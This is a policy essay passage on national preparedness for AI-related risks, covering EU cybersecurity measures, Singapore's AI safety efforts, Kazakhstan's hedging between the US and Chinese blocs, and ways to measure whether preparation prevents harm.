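A realistic exercise achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In October 2016 Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with more than 900 participants. It showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had fully carried out fewer than half of the recommendations.

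### European cyber defence on paper

The EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI dates from July 2026. Three months later, the PHP flaws took Dutch, French and Finnish public services offline. No government could have replaced its old systems over the summer, so the plan can't reasonably be blamed for the outages. Its success will depend mainly on national governments, which own most of the networks.

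Governments have a mixed record on these measures. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27, including the Netherlands and Finland, that they had not fully done so.

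The EU has also set up a reserve of private security companies that can help a country during a large attack. This is a robust measure because the companies can help whether or not the attacker used AI. In 2025 the Commission gave the EU's cybersecurity agency €36 million to run the reserve for three years. That is €12 million a year, or less than €500,000 per member state. It might be enough for one or two serious incidents at a time, but a flaw like the ones in PHP can hit all 27 countries on the same day.

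### Singapore and Kazakhstan

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier AI developer. In 2024 its government announced more than S$1 billion of AI spending over five years, mostly for computing power, skills and industry. That comes to roughly S$33 per resident a year. The government also turned an existing university research centre into a national AI safety institute, which was cheaper than creating a new one.

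Singapore's government has looked for work that larger countries neglect. In late 2024 it organised a test in which people from nine Asian countries checked four language models for cultural stereotypes, both in English and in their own languages. An American developer might easily overlook a prejudice expressed in Malay or Tamil. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States and China to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

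Singapore's SEA-LION language models specialise in Southeast Asian languages. Their developers start from foreign open-weight models and train them further. They had used American models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 they released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting models from several suppliers is a cheap way to avoid depending on one, and it works well while the frontier premium is small. In Chokepoint World, SEA-LION would fall behind along with the models it is built on.

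Atlas Institute (2025) presents Singapore as evidence that a country can be strategically relevant in AI even though it cannot be sovereign. The example is attractive, but other countries may find it hard to copy because Singapore is rich, pays its officials well, and already attracts a lot of business from both great powers.

Kazakhstan has hedged more openly. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and important minerals. It also has a data-centre deal involving Nvidia and worth up to $10 billion, and growing Chinese investment.

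Membership of both groups would be useful in most of the futures above, but it is least secure in an arms race, when a hedge would matter most. The US State Department has already said that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while participating substantially in rival initiatives. Kazakhstan could lose its place in Pax Silica through a US decision, much as Samsung lost Mythos.

### Has preparation changed an outcome?

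No government appears to have shown that its preparations for AI prevented a measurable amount of harm. Britain, Canada, the EU and Singapore can list staff, budgets, tests and meetings, but none of these measures harm prevented. The Dutch and Finnish authorities may have stopped some attacks in October by switching off their services, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been otherwise. They were also following ordinary security advice.

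OpenAI said in September 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them had led to fixes. A government team had therefore improved a foreign company's product. Whether anyone would have exploited those weaknesses is unknown, and OpenAI's own testers might have found them later.

The lack of proof is not surprising, since the programmes are new and the disasters they prepare for have mostly not happened. The effect of preparation is much easier to measure when a danger recurs. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. The country then trained volunteers to spread warnings and built thousands of shelters. Cyclone Sidr, also very powerful, killed about 3,400 people in 2007. Storms differ, and forecasts had improved too, but few experts doubt that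 preparation saved a great many lives.

Cyberattacks recur as well, so a health ministry could test its defences in a similar way. It might upgrade 100 randomly chosen hospitals in the first year and another 100 in the second, then compare the two groups at the end of the first year. The number of successful attacks would be weak evidence of whether the upgrades worked. If they cut the yearly risk from 10% to 5%, the ministry would expect five attacks in the upgraded group and ten in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

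The ministry would learn more by hiring people to try to break into the computer systems of all 200 hospitals using the best open-weight model available. If they got into 80 of the hospitals without upgrades and 40 of the upgraded ones, the ministry would have good evidence that the upgrades worked. It could repeat the test whenever a much better model came out.
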